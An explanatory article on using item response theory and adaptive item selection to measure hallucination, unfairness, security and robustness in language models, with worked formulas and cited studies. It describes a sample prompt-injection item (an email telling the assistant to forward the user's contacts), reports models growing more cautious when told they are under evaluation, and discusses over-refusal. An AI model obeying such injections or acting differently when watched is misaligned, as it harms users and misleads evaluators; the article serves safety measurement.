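# Adaptive item selection for measuring hallucination, unfairness, security and robustness in language models

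## Fixed suites, latent traits and how an adaptive test works

In adaptive testing, each answer helps decide the next question. Candidates who do well get harder questions and those who struggle get easier ones, so the examiner reaches a dependable score sooner than with a test that is the same for everyone. The method comes from psychometrics, which measures abilities, attitudes and other traits that can't be observed directly. Researchers have recently applied it to language models, mostly to measure what the models can do. A smaller and newer part of this work examines how often they misbehave, and whether a short, well-chosen test can measure that as well as a long one.

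### Four kinds of failure

Such a test is made up of items, each consisting of one prompt and a rule for scoring the response. An item's form depends on the failure it is meant to detect.

A model hallucinates when it states a falsehood as fact. A test item for hallucination might ask which novel won the Booker Prize in 1962. The prize began in 1969, so a model passes if it points this out and fails if it names a book. Unfairness often involves using a stereotype to fill a gap in the facts. A test item might say that Maria and Tom work at the same hospital, one as a surgeon and the other as a nurse, and ask which of them is the nurse. The text doesn't give enough information to tell, so a model that answers "Maria" fails.

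In a typical security item, the user asks for a summary of an email that contains a line telling the assistant to forward the user's contacts to a strange address. This is a prompt injection, and the model fails if it obeys. A direct request for help making a weapon is also a security item, because the model again fails by complying. Robustness means that a model's answers stay consistent under changes that shouldn't matter. An item might present the question "Is 91 a prime number?" twice, once with a typo, and the model fails if its two answers differ.

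### What a fixed suite measures

The usual way to measure hallucination, unfairness, security or robustness is a fixed suite, in which every model gets every item and the score is the average. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice across safety benchmarks, even though their content differs. The method is simple and anyone can check it, but the paper estimates that a full set of modern safety benchmarks requires on the order of 100,000 responses. *Position* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which urges AI evaluators to learn from human testing, reports that running one model through HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, takes more than 4,000 hours of GPU time or $10,000 in access fees.

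Much of that money buys little information. Anthropic Red Team is a benchmark of 1,000 hostile dialogues written by people, and 67 of the 77 models that Spagliardi and colleagues examined on it scored above 0.95. So on most of its items, nearly every model gives the same safe response, which barely helps to tell models apart. Items that nearly every model fails have the same defect. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) started with 192 models and 5,255 items from eight benchmarks. They first had to discard 188 items that had no valid responses or on which all the models got the same result. They kept the items on which nearly all the models got the same result.

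An item that every model passes still counts towards an absolute failure rate, so it is needed to measure how often a model fails on exactly this collection of prompts. But it does not help to compare models, and the average gives it the same weight as an item that half the models fail.

### The two-parameter model

To do better, the examiner needs a way to predict how a given model will respond to a given item. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of such prediction models. It assumes that behind the responses lies a latent trait, written θ: an unobserved tendency such as truthfulness or strictness in refusing harmful requests. Both 2026 studies use the two-parameter logistic version, or 2PL:

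P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P is the probability of the desired response, which for a safety item is the safe one. The difficulty b is the trait level at which a model has a 50% chance of giving that response. The discrimination a sets how steeply the probability rises around that level. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The trait and the difficulty are on the same scale, so P depends only on the difference between them, multiplied by a.

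Take a model with θ = 1 and two injection items, both with a = 2. Item A has a well-hidden instruction and b = 0.5. The exponent is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model resists the injection about three times in four. Item B is a clumsy attempt with b = −2. Its exponent is 2 × (1 + 2) = 6, and σ(6) is 0.998, so the model almost always resists it.

The zero point of the scale is a convention. Analysts usually set it at the average of the models whose responses they used to estimate a and b, and use one standard deviation as the unit. A model with θ = 1 is therefore one standard deviation better than that group's average. θ is not a failure rate, and a model's θ would change if the group changed.

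Comparisons by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues support using two parameters. A simpler model that gives every item the same discrimination fitted worse on all eight of their benchmarks, while adding parameters for lucky guesses and careless slips brought next to no improvement. Within each benchmark, the estimated discriminations differed by roughly a factor of ten, which makes it worthwhile to choose among items.

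### How much one response is worth

Fisher information measures how much a response to an item should narrow the estimate of θ. The general recipe divides the square of the curve's slope by the variance of the response. A pass-or-fail response has variance P(1 − P), and the slope of the 2PL curve is aP(1 − P). Square the slope, divide by the variance, and what remains is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, which by definition happens when θ = b. A predictable response adds little information, so if a model is nearly certain to pass, seeing it pass barely changes the estimate. The factor a² enters because a steep curve turns a small difference in the trait into a large difference in the chance of passing. At θ = b the information is exactly a²/4, so doubling the discrimination quadruples the information, and a tenfold range of discriminations gives a hundredfold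 range of peak information.

For the model with θ = 1 the arithmetic looks like this, with two less discriminating items added:

| Item | a | b | P at θ = 1 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 0.998 | 0.010 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| D | 1 | −2 | 0.95 | 0.045 |

Item A gives about eighty times as much information as item B. Items C and D show that higher discrimination does not always mean more information, despite the a² rule. When a model's ability is near the item's difficulty, the high-discrimination item gives much more information (A against C). When ability is far from the difficulty, the low-discrimination item gives more (D against B), because the high-discrimination item's curve has already flattened.

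Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. To reduce the standard error to 0.3, an examiner would need about 15 items like A, or more than 1,100 like B.

The same arithmetic is a reason for caution when comparing models near the top of a benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues estimated θ for the 67 models that scored above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team and got values from 1.19 to 6.06. They interpret this spread as extra resolution where the raw score saturates. They may be right, but with 1,000 items, a score of 0.957 means 43 failures and a score of 0.999 means one. The estimates for the safest models therefore depend on a handful of failures and the assumed shape of the curve, so the order of these models is more believable than the distances between them.

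### Choosing items one at a time

An adaptive test uses the information formula to choose each item. It starts from a provisional estimate of θ, usually the average θ of the models already tested. The program searches the item bank, the pool of items with known a and b, for the unused item with the most information at the current estimate. The model responds, a judge scores the response, and the program revises the estimate. The program keeps selecting items this way until it meets a stopping rule, such as a fixed number of items or a small enough standard error.

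Han and Huh, in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, work through a bank of four items. At a trait estimate of 0.5, the best choice is an item with a = 1 and b = 0.5. At 1.5, it is an item with a = 2 and b = 2, whose steepness makes up for its difficulty being half a unit from the estimate. The rule strongly favors steep items and never selects an item with a = 0.5 at any trait level between −3 and 3, so part of the bank goes unused. Han and Huh multiply a by a constant of 1.702, a convention from older work. Values of a from two programs are comparable only if both programs include the constant or both leave it out.

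The main alternative is a static subset, a short selection of items fixed in advance and given to every model. In one of their methods, Spagliardi and colleagues add up each item's information over a group of training models and keep the items with the highest totals. Like an ordinary benchmark, a static subset needs no software to choose items during the test, and two models' scores come from identical prompts. However, a subset that suits the average model reveals little about an unusually safe or unusually reckless one, because many of the items are far from that model's level. An adaptive test selects items closer to that level. Both 2026 studies report that static subsets and adaptive tests can each stand in for much longer suites.

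Neither can create information that the item bank lacks. *Evaluation Examples are not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a hypothetical benchmark that has easy items (b from 0 to 1), medium ones (2 to 3) and hard ones (6 to 7), but none between 3 and 6. If the leading model's ability is 4, a challenger cannot reliably overtake it until the challenger's ability passes 6, because no items in the gap can separate them. Choosing items more cleverly would not help, so someone would have to write new items to fill the gap.

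### From examination halls to language models

In *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trace adaptive testing to Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905. Computers took over item selection from the 1950s on, psychometric models based on item response theory (IRT) came into use in the 1970s and 1980s, and large admissions tests such as the GRE and the GMAT became adaptive in the 1990s. Han and Huh note that the licensing examination for nurses in the United States is also adaptive.

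Rodriguez and colleagues applied the method to public rankings of language systems, using the responses of 161 systems to 11,873 items from SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test. They estimated item properties from 80% of the systems, treated the rest as new, and tested how quickly different ways of choosing items reproduced the new systems' full ranking. With few items, choosing by information or by discrimination worked better than choosing at random. Choosing the hardest items worked worse than random, as the formula predicts, because a very hard item is as uninformative as a very easy one.

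The position paper by Zhuang and colleagues summarizes this result as 50 items out of nearly 1,000 giving a rank correlation of 0.9 with the full test (on Kendall's measure, where 1 means identical order). That pool size does not match the 11,873 items of the original experiment. Rodriguez and colleagues also summed each item's information over all the newcomers, so every system got the same items. The selection adapted to the group as it went along, which places it between a static subset and a test that adapts to each model separately. The result is good evidence that a few items can reproduce most of a ranking, but weaker evidence for tailoring the items to each model.

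Zhuang and colleagues ran two trials on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. In a simulation with responses generated from the IRT model, adaptive selection matched the accuracy of random selection with at most 20% of the items. With real responses from 20 language models, it needed about 60% of the items to reach the best agreement with the full ranking. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the trials measured different things. Still, a simulation that assumes IRT is correct will tend to overstate how well IRT-based selection works.

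All of this concerns ability. In a passage headed "Evaluation Beyond Ability", the position paper says that ethics, bias, security and robustness are just as important to assess, and suggests that psychometrics has tools for them too. The tools it lists come mostly from attitude research, such as scales on which the model rates its agreement with a statement about itself. Such scales don't count failures. A model may well agree that it treats everyone fairly and still make a stereotyped choice, such as picking Maria as the nurse. The two 2026 studies instead applied the 2PL to scored behaviour, mainly refusals of harmful requests.

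The position paper argues that methods built for testing people can work on language models because the models resemble one another. They share an architecture, a training objective and probably much of their training text, so test items should fall in a similar order of difficulty for new models as for earlier ones. This is plausible, but it is an empirical assumption that could prove wrong. Zhuang and colleagues themselves leave open whether AI will need a psychometrics of its own.

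### What has to hold

The transfer depends on three conditions, and language models strain each of them.

The underlying trait must stay constant during the test, but individual answers can vary because the 2PL predicts a probability. Zhuang and colleagues show ChatGPT giving four different answers to a question asked five times in separate sessions, and they cite work in which a synonym or a small spelling error changed a model's response. Instructions can shift the trait itself. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text) telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, the estimated trait rose by a median of 1.69 units on a benchmark of harmful requests. An estimate of θ therefore applies to a model together with its instructions and settings. Robustness is a special case because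 the test measures the instability itself, so an answer that changes after a typing error counts as a failure rather than as noise, which it would be in a test of truthfulness.

The desired response must also grow more likely as the trait increases. For ability this hardly needs saying, since more skill never hurts. For tendencies it can be false. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of risk aversion: a reckless model makes bad bets, and an extremely cautious one turns down good ones. They replace the single rising curve with the product of a rising and a falling one,

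P ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

which gives a hill with its top midway between the limits b₁ and b₂. Push the upper limit out to infinity and the 2PL comes back. The difficulty is a live one for at least two of the four failures. A model can avoid stereotyping one group by leaning against another. It can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer anything.

A simpler solution is to put the opposing demands in separate tests, each measuring its own trait, so that a higher estimate is always better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this by fitting a separate 2PL to each benchmark. Their estimates for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless requests that look harmful had a correlation of about −0.7, so a single "safety" trait would have represented the two poorly.

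Finally, responses must be independent once the trait is known. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (Perrett and Kanopka, 2026), a paper on statistics in the social sciences, lists this among the core assumptions of the 2PL, along with a rising curve and a single trait that drives the responses. Independence means that the probability of a string of responses is the product of their separate probabilities, which allows the information from each item to be added up.

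Starting each item in a fresh conversation helps a language model satisfy the condition but does not guarantee it. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), a model that kept its history had built up about 201 kilobytes of earlier context after 299 questions, any of which could affect the next answer. But a model with no memory can still break the condition when items are closely related. If ten items paraphrase one harmful request, a model will pass all ten if it has learned to refuse that request and fail all ten if it has not, whatever its general strictness. The test would then count one piece of evidence as ten and report a standard error about a third of its proper size. This risk is common because safety benchmarks often build many items from one template, and an adaptive test is less able to average out the error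 because it uses so few items.

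## Deciding what the test must report

Evaluators have to decide what a test must report before they choose its items. A team that has just retrained a model may want to know only whether the new version refuses harmful requests more reliably than the old one, while a regulator may want assurance that the model almost never explains how to make a nerve agent. Both could use the same item bank, but they need different numbers, and a selection method that works well for the team can be useless to the regulator.

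### Four possible targets

| What the test reports | Question it answers | Suitable way to choose items |
|---|---|---|
| Full-suite score | What share of this suite would the model pass? | Random items, or unequal sampling with reweighting; informative items if a fitted formula converts the result |
| Ranking | Which models do better than which? | Informative items, adaptive or static |
| Trait estimate with its error | How strict or truthful is this model, and how precise is the estimate? | Adaptive selection by information |
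| Upper limit on a failure rate | How often could this model fail at most? | Random items from a stated population, or unequal sampling with known probabilities |

The average score on a random selection of items is a fair estimate of the full-suite score, but the average on informative items is not, because those are the items whose outcomes were hardest to predict. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve, using models that have taken the full suite, to predict the full-suite score from a short test's score and trait estimate. The prediction carries over to a new model only if that model's answers on the short test are related to its answers on the rest of the suite in the same way as for earlier models.

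A short test can rank models correctly even if its scores are wrong, as when it scores every model ten points too high. Spagliardi and colleagues design their adaptive tests to reproduce the order of models on the full benchmark. But a ranking doesn't show how safe any model is in absolute terms, and the safest of ten models may still comply with a third of harmful requests.

An adaptive test produces a trait estimate, θ, which the 2PL can convert into a failure rate by averaging 1 − P over every item in the bank, with P calculated at the estimated θ. This may work well for common failures, but it is unreliable for rare ones because the models used in calibration produced few failures from which to estimate the far ends of the item response curves.

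### What a clean run proves

Suppose a model passes 300 items that a tester drew at random from a large population. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the failure rate were above about 1%, a run of 300 items would have no failures less than 5% of the time, so after such a run the tester can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The "rule of three" approximates this limit as 3/n for n items without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) credits the reasoning to Clopper and Pearson, who published in 1934. Their method also covers runs with failures. With one failure in 300 items the limit rises to about 1.6%, and with three to about 2.6%.

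Lower limits require many more items. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean items, and a limit of 0.001% takes about 300,000. Showing that a fix has worked is harder still. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a tester who wants to know whether a model's harm rate is 0.1% or half that. A clean run on 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, which is very weak evidence for the lower rate. If the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts are enough to shift the odds tenfold. When the higher rate is below roughly 0.0014%, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot shift the odds by a factor of two.

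All of this assumes independent items, and the limit applies only to the population they came from. Testing three hundred random items from a bank therefore limits the estimated failure rate on that bank, but not on the prompts users type. OpenAI tries to close this gap by replaying past conversations with a new model before its release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), replayed conversations gave better estimates of later failure rates than deliberately difficult prompts in six of nine categories of disallowed content. These six included all four categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying conversations is still direct sampling, so it cannot measure very low failure rates precisely.

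If the 300 clean items came from an adaptive test instead, the tester could not claim the 1% limit or any other. One reason is that the share of items failed in an adaptive test differs from the failure rate across the whole bank. The program looks for items that the model has an even chance of passing, so a model that fails 1% of the bank may fail nearly half of the items it gets.

The items that the program never picks are the more dangerous problem. A bank of 10,000 items might include 200 harmful requests in an unusual dialect. If strict and lenient models fail these requests equally often, the requests have close to zero discrimination and therefore provide almost no information. A model that fails all 200 has a failure rate of 2%, yet it could pass all 300 items in a test made up of informative ones. A random draw of 300 items would miss all 200 requests only about 0.2% of the time.

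### Reweighting the results

A tester can concentrate on suspicious items and still report an honest rate, provided that every item has a known chance of selection and none has a chance of zero. Survey statisticians have long done this by letting each response stand for the items that the sample left out. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, apply to language models, is

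R̂ = (1/N) Σ fᵢ / πᵢ

The sum runs over the items in the sample, N is the size of the bank, fᵢ is 1 if the model fails item i and 0 if it passes, and πᵢ is the probability that the sample includes item i.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 items, 100 of which look risky. The tester draws 50 of the risky items (π = 1/2) and 50 of the 900 others (π = 1/18). The model fails ten of the risky items and one of the others. The plain average is 11 failures in 100, or 11%. The reweighted estimate is (10 × 2 + 1 × 18) / 1,000, or 3.8%. The one failure among the ordinary items counts for almost as much as the ten risky ones, which is correct on average but makes the estimate unstable. If the model had passed that item, the estimate would have been 2%.

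Ordinary adaptive selection breaks the rule about zero chances. It always takes the most informative item, so part of the bank has no chance of selection and no weight can make up for it. The remedy is to pick items partly by lot. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, work out such a procedure. From the model's answers so far, the program predicts a probability p̂ⱼ of passing each item j. It then draws the next item, I, with probability q(I), spreading a small share of the probability evenly over the bank (5% is a good default) so that nothing drops out. Each response z, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, contributes

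φ = (1/N) Σ p̂ⱼ + (z − p̂_I) / (N · q(I))

The first term is the predicted pass rate over the entire bank. The second corrects it by the difference between the observed and predicted results on the item just used, divided by that item's chance of selection. The average of φ over all steps is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, though poor predictions widen the interval. The procedure still favors uncertain items, but less strongly than always picking the most informative item would. Wu and colleagues show that the ideal q is proportional to √(p(1 − p)).

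The procedure was tested on about 2,200 language models and two collections of ability benchmarks. With complete records of earlier models, its intervals were as narrow as those from four to five times as many random items, and close to 95% of them contained the true score. Without any records from the benchmark being tested, its intervals were only as narrow as those from at most 1.32 times as many random items.

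The intervals depend on a normal approximation, which is poor when failures are so rare that a sample contains only a few. Wu and colleagues also calculated a simple guaranteed margin of error that avoids the approximation. For 1,200 responses it was plus or minus 1.57, which is uninformative for a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1.

Large weights can also make an estimate less accurate. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used a small model to predict where a larger one would go wrong, sampled those items more often and weighted the results to correct for it. This typically reduced the estimate's error by 25% to 50% on text classification. Liu and colleagues adapted the same correction to tasks in which models write out their answers, and it did no better than random sampling. When the small model was confident about an item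 but the target was unsure, the item was unlikely to be selected and received a very large weight if it was. They therefore sorted items into five groups by the small model's uncertainty and sampled at random within each group, so that all items in a group share one weight. The saving averaged 22.9%. Failures that nobody predicted are often the ones that matter most, so a safety tester has good reason to prefer this method even though the saving is modest.

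### Failures too rare to sample

At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a tester who wants a standard error of a tenth of that rate needs about ten million random prompts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) make this calculation in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, then try to reduce the number of prompts by using the way failures cluster. They generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Their program uses early failures to identify which values are more often involved in failures, samples those values more often, and multiplies each failure by P/Q, the variant's original probability divided by its new one. This is the same reweighting idea, here called importance sampling. In the best case it needed 156 times fewer responses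 than uniform sampling, and in a less favorable case about four times fewer. But the program needs some failures to start from, and Kim and colleagues left out the combinations of model and problem in which they found too few.

Red teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that make a model misbehave, finds failures but does not give their probability, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method estimates this probability by searching in stages. It draws random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, generates variations whose responses are at least as severe, and repeats. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, and after two stages 30% of the prompts pass the threshold for a failure, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. With as few as 200 responses, the method gave estimates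 of how often models produce runaway output. It needs a graded measure of severity, because pass-or-fail scores can't show which prompts came closest to causing a failure. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens, so Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the result as a failure rate in real use.

Other researchers keep the prompts fixed and make the model fail more often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sampling from the altered version and reweighting the results to match the original. For a given prompt, 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model's word probabilities before and after safety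 training to find a direction in which failures become common, count failures there and extrapolate back. They estimate rates of about one in 100,000 with up to 1,000 labelled responses. Both methods require access to the model's internals or probabilities, which outside testers often lack.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ask what will happen over 100,000 queries if a test of 1,000 turns up nothing, which is closer to what a developer worries about. They give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query that the model refuses nearly every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. They found that the largest of these probabilities grow in a regular way with the number of queries. For example, if the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸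 and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has halved. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst in 10,000 will have 10⁻² and the worst in 100,000 will have 10⁻¹. In practice, they convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores in the test and the logarithm of how rare such scores are.

They checked this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Across all settings, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts are useful warnings, but they are not upper limits like the one given by the 300 clean items. The line depends on ten points from one test set, and the forecast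 assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries.

### Whether safety is one trait

The other three targets raise a different difficulty. A score, a ranking or a trait estimate for "safety" makes sense only if there is one thing to measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on this so far. They collected one response per item from models ranging from small open ones to commercial ones. After they had discarded the items that could not tell any models apart, these remained:

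| Benchmark | What it tests | Items kept | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | 1,318 | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | 817 | Truthfulness |
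| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | 802 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm, in health questions | 200 | Contextual harm |

The last column comes from a factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden variables that could produce the observed correlations. The method needs complete data, so the analysis covered only the 134 of 192 models with a valid score on every item. Each model had eight trait estimates, one per benchmark. A single factor explained 47% of the variance in these estimates and fitted badly, with a misfit of 0.32 on a standard index where analysts usually want less than 0.06. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. On another index, where the usual minimum is 0.95, two factors reached 0.88 and three reached 0.97.

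So one factor is too few, but the case for three is weaker than the case for two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion. One version of a test that compares the factors with random data supported three, and another supported two. When the researchers fitted a model to the individual items instead of the eight estimates, two dimensions scored best on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. Predictions for language models left out of the fitting improved greatly with the second dimension, less than half as much with the third and very little with the fourth.

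The third factor also calls for caution because it depends on only two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC. Their trait estimates correlate at 0.58, and the factor correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness. They are also the only two of the eight benchmarks that score responses by string matching, a search for set phrases, so part of what they share could be the scoring method. The factor names are rough summaries. For example, Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests but groups with TruthfulQA, not with the other refusal benchmarks.

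There is stronger evidence that refusal strictness and truthfulness are nearly independent. The two factors had a correlation of 0.01, so knowing how readily a model refuses gives practically no information about how truthful it is. A report that merges the two therefore loses information about one of them.

### Scores that pull in opposite directions

OR-Bench-Hard belongs to the refusal factor with its sign reversed because a refusal earns a point on HarmBench but loses one on OR-Bench-Hard, where the requests are harmless. If a model becomes quicker to refuse anything suspicious, its HarmBench score will rise and its OR-Bench-Hard score will fall, even though only one tendency has changed.

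Averaging the two hides that tendency. Say a strict model scores 95% on HarmBench, 90% on SORRY-Bench and 30% on OR-Bench-Hard, and a lenient one scores 65%, 60% and 90%. Both average 72%. If the tester reverses the OR-Bench-Hard score so that it counts refusals, the strict model averages 85% and the lenient one 45%.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues made this comparison with the same three benchmarks and adaptive tests of 25 items. With the plain average, the short test's ranking of new models correlated at 0.79 with the full ranking. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the correlation to 0.96. Among seven combinations of benchmarks, those whose benchmarks agreed in direction were nearly always easier to recover from a few items. For the average of all eight benchmarks, reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the correlation for randomly chosen items from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger gain than any of their selection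 algorithms achieved on the unreversed average. They conclude that estimating an incoherent composite more efficiently does not make it coherent.

The reversal improves precision, but it also changes what the test measures. The new average measures strictness, so a model can get the highest score by refusing everything, though nobody would want to call that model the safest. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, warns that over-refusal can be mistaken for robustness. It compares the problem to that of a medical test, which has to detect illness without raising false alarms in healthy people.

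With suitable weights, the average of a model's scores on harmful and harmless requests measures how well it tells the two apart, which is arguably what a developer cares about. This average is hard to estimate from a few items because models differ most in strictness, which cancels out and leaves a smaller difference to detect. That is a reason to report the two scores side by side, and to combine them only with weights that someone is prepared to defend.

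### Traits with a best value in the middle

Separate tests work when each kind of error has its own prompts, but sometimes a single item penalizes both too much and too little of a trait. For example, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless model takes the 1% chance of $500, and an overcautious one takes the certain $10.

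The cautious and reckless models both fail the item, and the 2PL uses only the pass or fail result. Because it assumes that more caution always improves the chance of passing, it would give both models the same low estimate of caution, although they are at opposite ends of the scale. An adaptive test would add to the error. After the cautious model failed, the program would lower its estimate of that model's caution and choose the next item to suit a more reckless model.

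The hill-shaped curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use instead has a flaw in its basic form. If the band between the limits b₁ and b₂ is two units wide and the slope is 1, the peak is only 0.53, so even a perfectly balanced model would seem to fail about half the time. They therefore rescale it:

P = σ(a′(θ − b₁)) · σ(a′(b₂ − θ)) / σ(a′r)², with a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

Here r is half the width of the band. The division raises the peak to 1, and the steeper slope a′ keeps the probability near one half at the limits even when the band is narrow. For the betting item, with limits at −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion and a = 1, the probability of success is 1 at θ = −1, about 0.54 at either limit and about 0.04 two units outside the band.

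One such item cannot separate the reckless model from the overcautious one either, but items with different bands can. If the choice is between a certain $10 and a 50% chance of $12, the overcautious model passes the item and the reckless one may fail. The width of the band also determines how strong a preference a model can have and still pass. Suppose a model has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to failure. If the blue pot holds $200, a model with a much stronger preference for red can still choose correctly. Tests of unfairness often resemble the $101 case, since they leave almost no room for a preference in either direction.

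In their experiments, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read each item and assign its band from a written scale running from −3 to +3, instead of estimating the limits from the responses of many models. The trait estimate therefore doesn't depend on which models are used for calibration, but any mistake GPT-4.1 makes directly affects the result. The researchers wrote roughly 250 easy items for each of four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and making claims about things one knows nothing about. They then instructed twelve language models to show each tendency to seven different degrees.

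For most combinations of model and tendency, the estimate had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instruction. For introversion, however, the correlation was 0.60 for GPT-4o and only 0.12 for a model called Nemo. When the correlation is low, it is hard to know whether the model did not follow the instruction or the test failed to detect the change.

Predicting behavior on other tasks is a harder test. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used six benchmarks not designed around any of these tendencies and predicted which items a model would get right, first from the abilities each item requires and then from abilities and tendencies together. On a benchmark the predictor had not seen in training, adding tendencies raised accuracy by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On benchmarks it had seen, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. A follow-up, *A Battery for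 AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), proposes a general set of tendencies with ready-made item banks, so that results from different studies can be compared.

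## Scoring responses and calibrating the item bank

Whichever number a tester wants to report, the model's text responses must first be scored. A model asked for a bomb recipe may refuse flatly, lecture the user, help a little or help completely, but the 2PL accepts only a pass or a fail. Someone has to write a rule for which responses pass and choose a judge to apply it. The tester can then calibrate the bank, which means estimating each item's difficulty and discrimination from the verdicts on many models. Scoring mistakes carry over into these estimates, where they are much harder to spot.

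### What counts as a failure

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the criterion, a statement of which responses count as failures, from the judge that applies it. The paper finds that researchers studying jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) seldom write the criterion down. Without a written criterion, it is unclear what a claim such as "the judge is 90% accurate" means.

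The prompts need the same scrutiny. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They found that answering one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The earlier study had reported failure rates of 31% to 52% on the 160 prompts without any jailbreak. Those rates probably reflect the prompts more than the models. Such items also distort calibration, because a safe model may answer the question about dating apps while an overcautious one refuses, and the item then measures overcaution.

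Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored responses with the judge prescribed by each benchmark's makers. Across eight benchmarks, the judges included phrase matching, a general language model, a language model fine-tuned for the job, a classifier, and BLEURT-20, which rates how similar two texts are. This keeps the scores comparable with published ones, but it mixes differences between benchmarks with differences between judges. Judges also sometimes return no valid verdict, and 35 of the 169 models with complete responses had at least one response without a score. Dropping a few such responses does little harm if they are ordinary, but if a judge model refuses to score the most graphic material, the dropped responses may be the worst failures.

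Some judges return grades instead of verdicts. AIR-Bench 2024 grades how severely a response violates a policy. Spagliardi and colleagues reduced all scores to safe or unsafe so that one kind of statistical model would fit all six of their benchmarks. When grades are reduced to two categories, the cut-off becomes part of the item. Suppose a judge gives 0 for a refusal, 0.5 for partial help and 1 for full help. A model that always helps partially passes every item if only a 1 counts as failure, but fails every item if 0.5 counts too. A tester therefore has to fix the cut-off before calibrating and recalibrate after changing it.

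The graded response model, which is related to the 2PL, avoids the cut-off by estimating a separate threshold for each grade. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) apply it to the judges themselves in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. Among other things, they check whether a judge model's measurements stay consistent when its instructions are reworded.

### When the judge is wrong

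A judge can miss real failures, and it can flag acceptable responses. Write α for the true failure rate, TPR (true positive rate) for the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR (false positive rate) for the share of acceptable responses that it flags. On average,

observed rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

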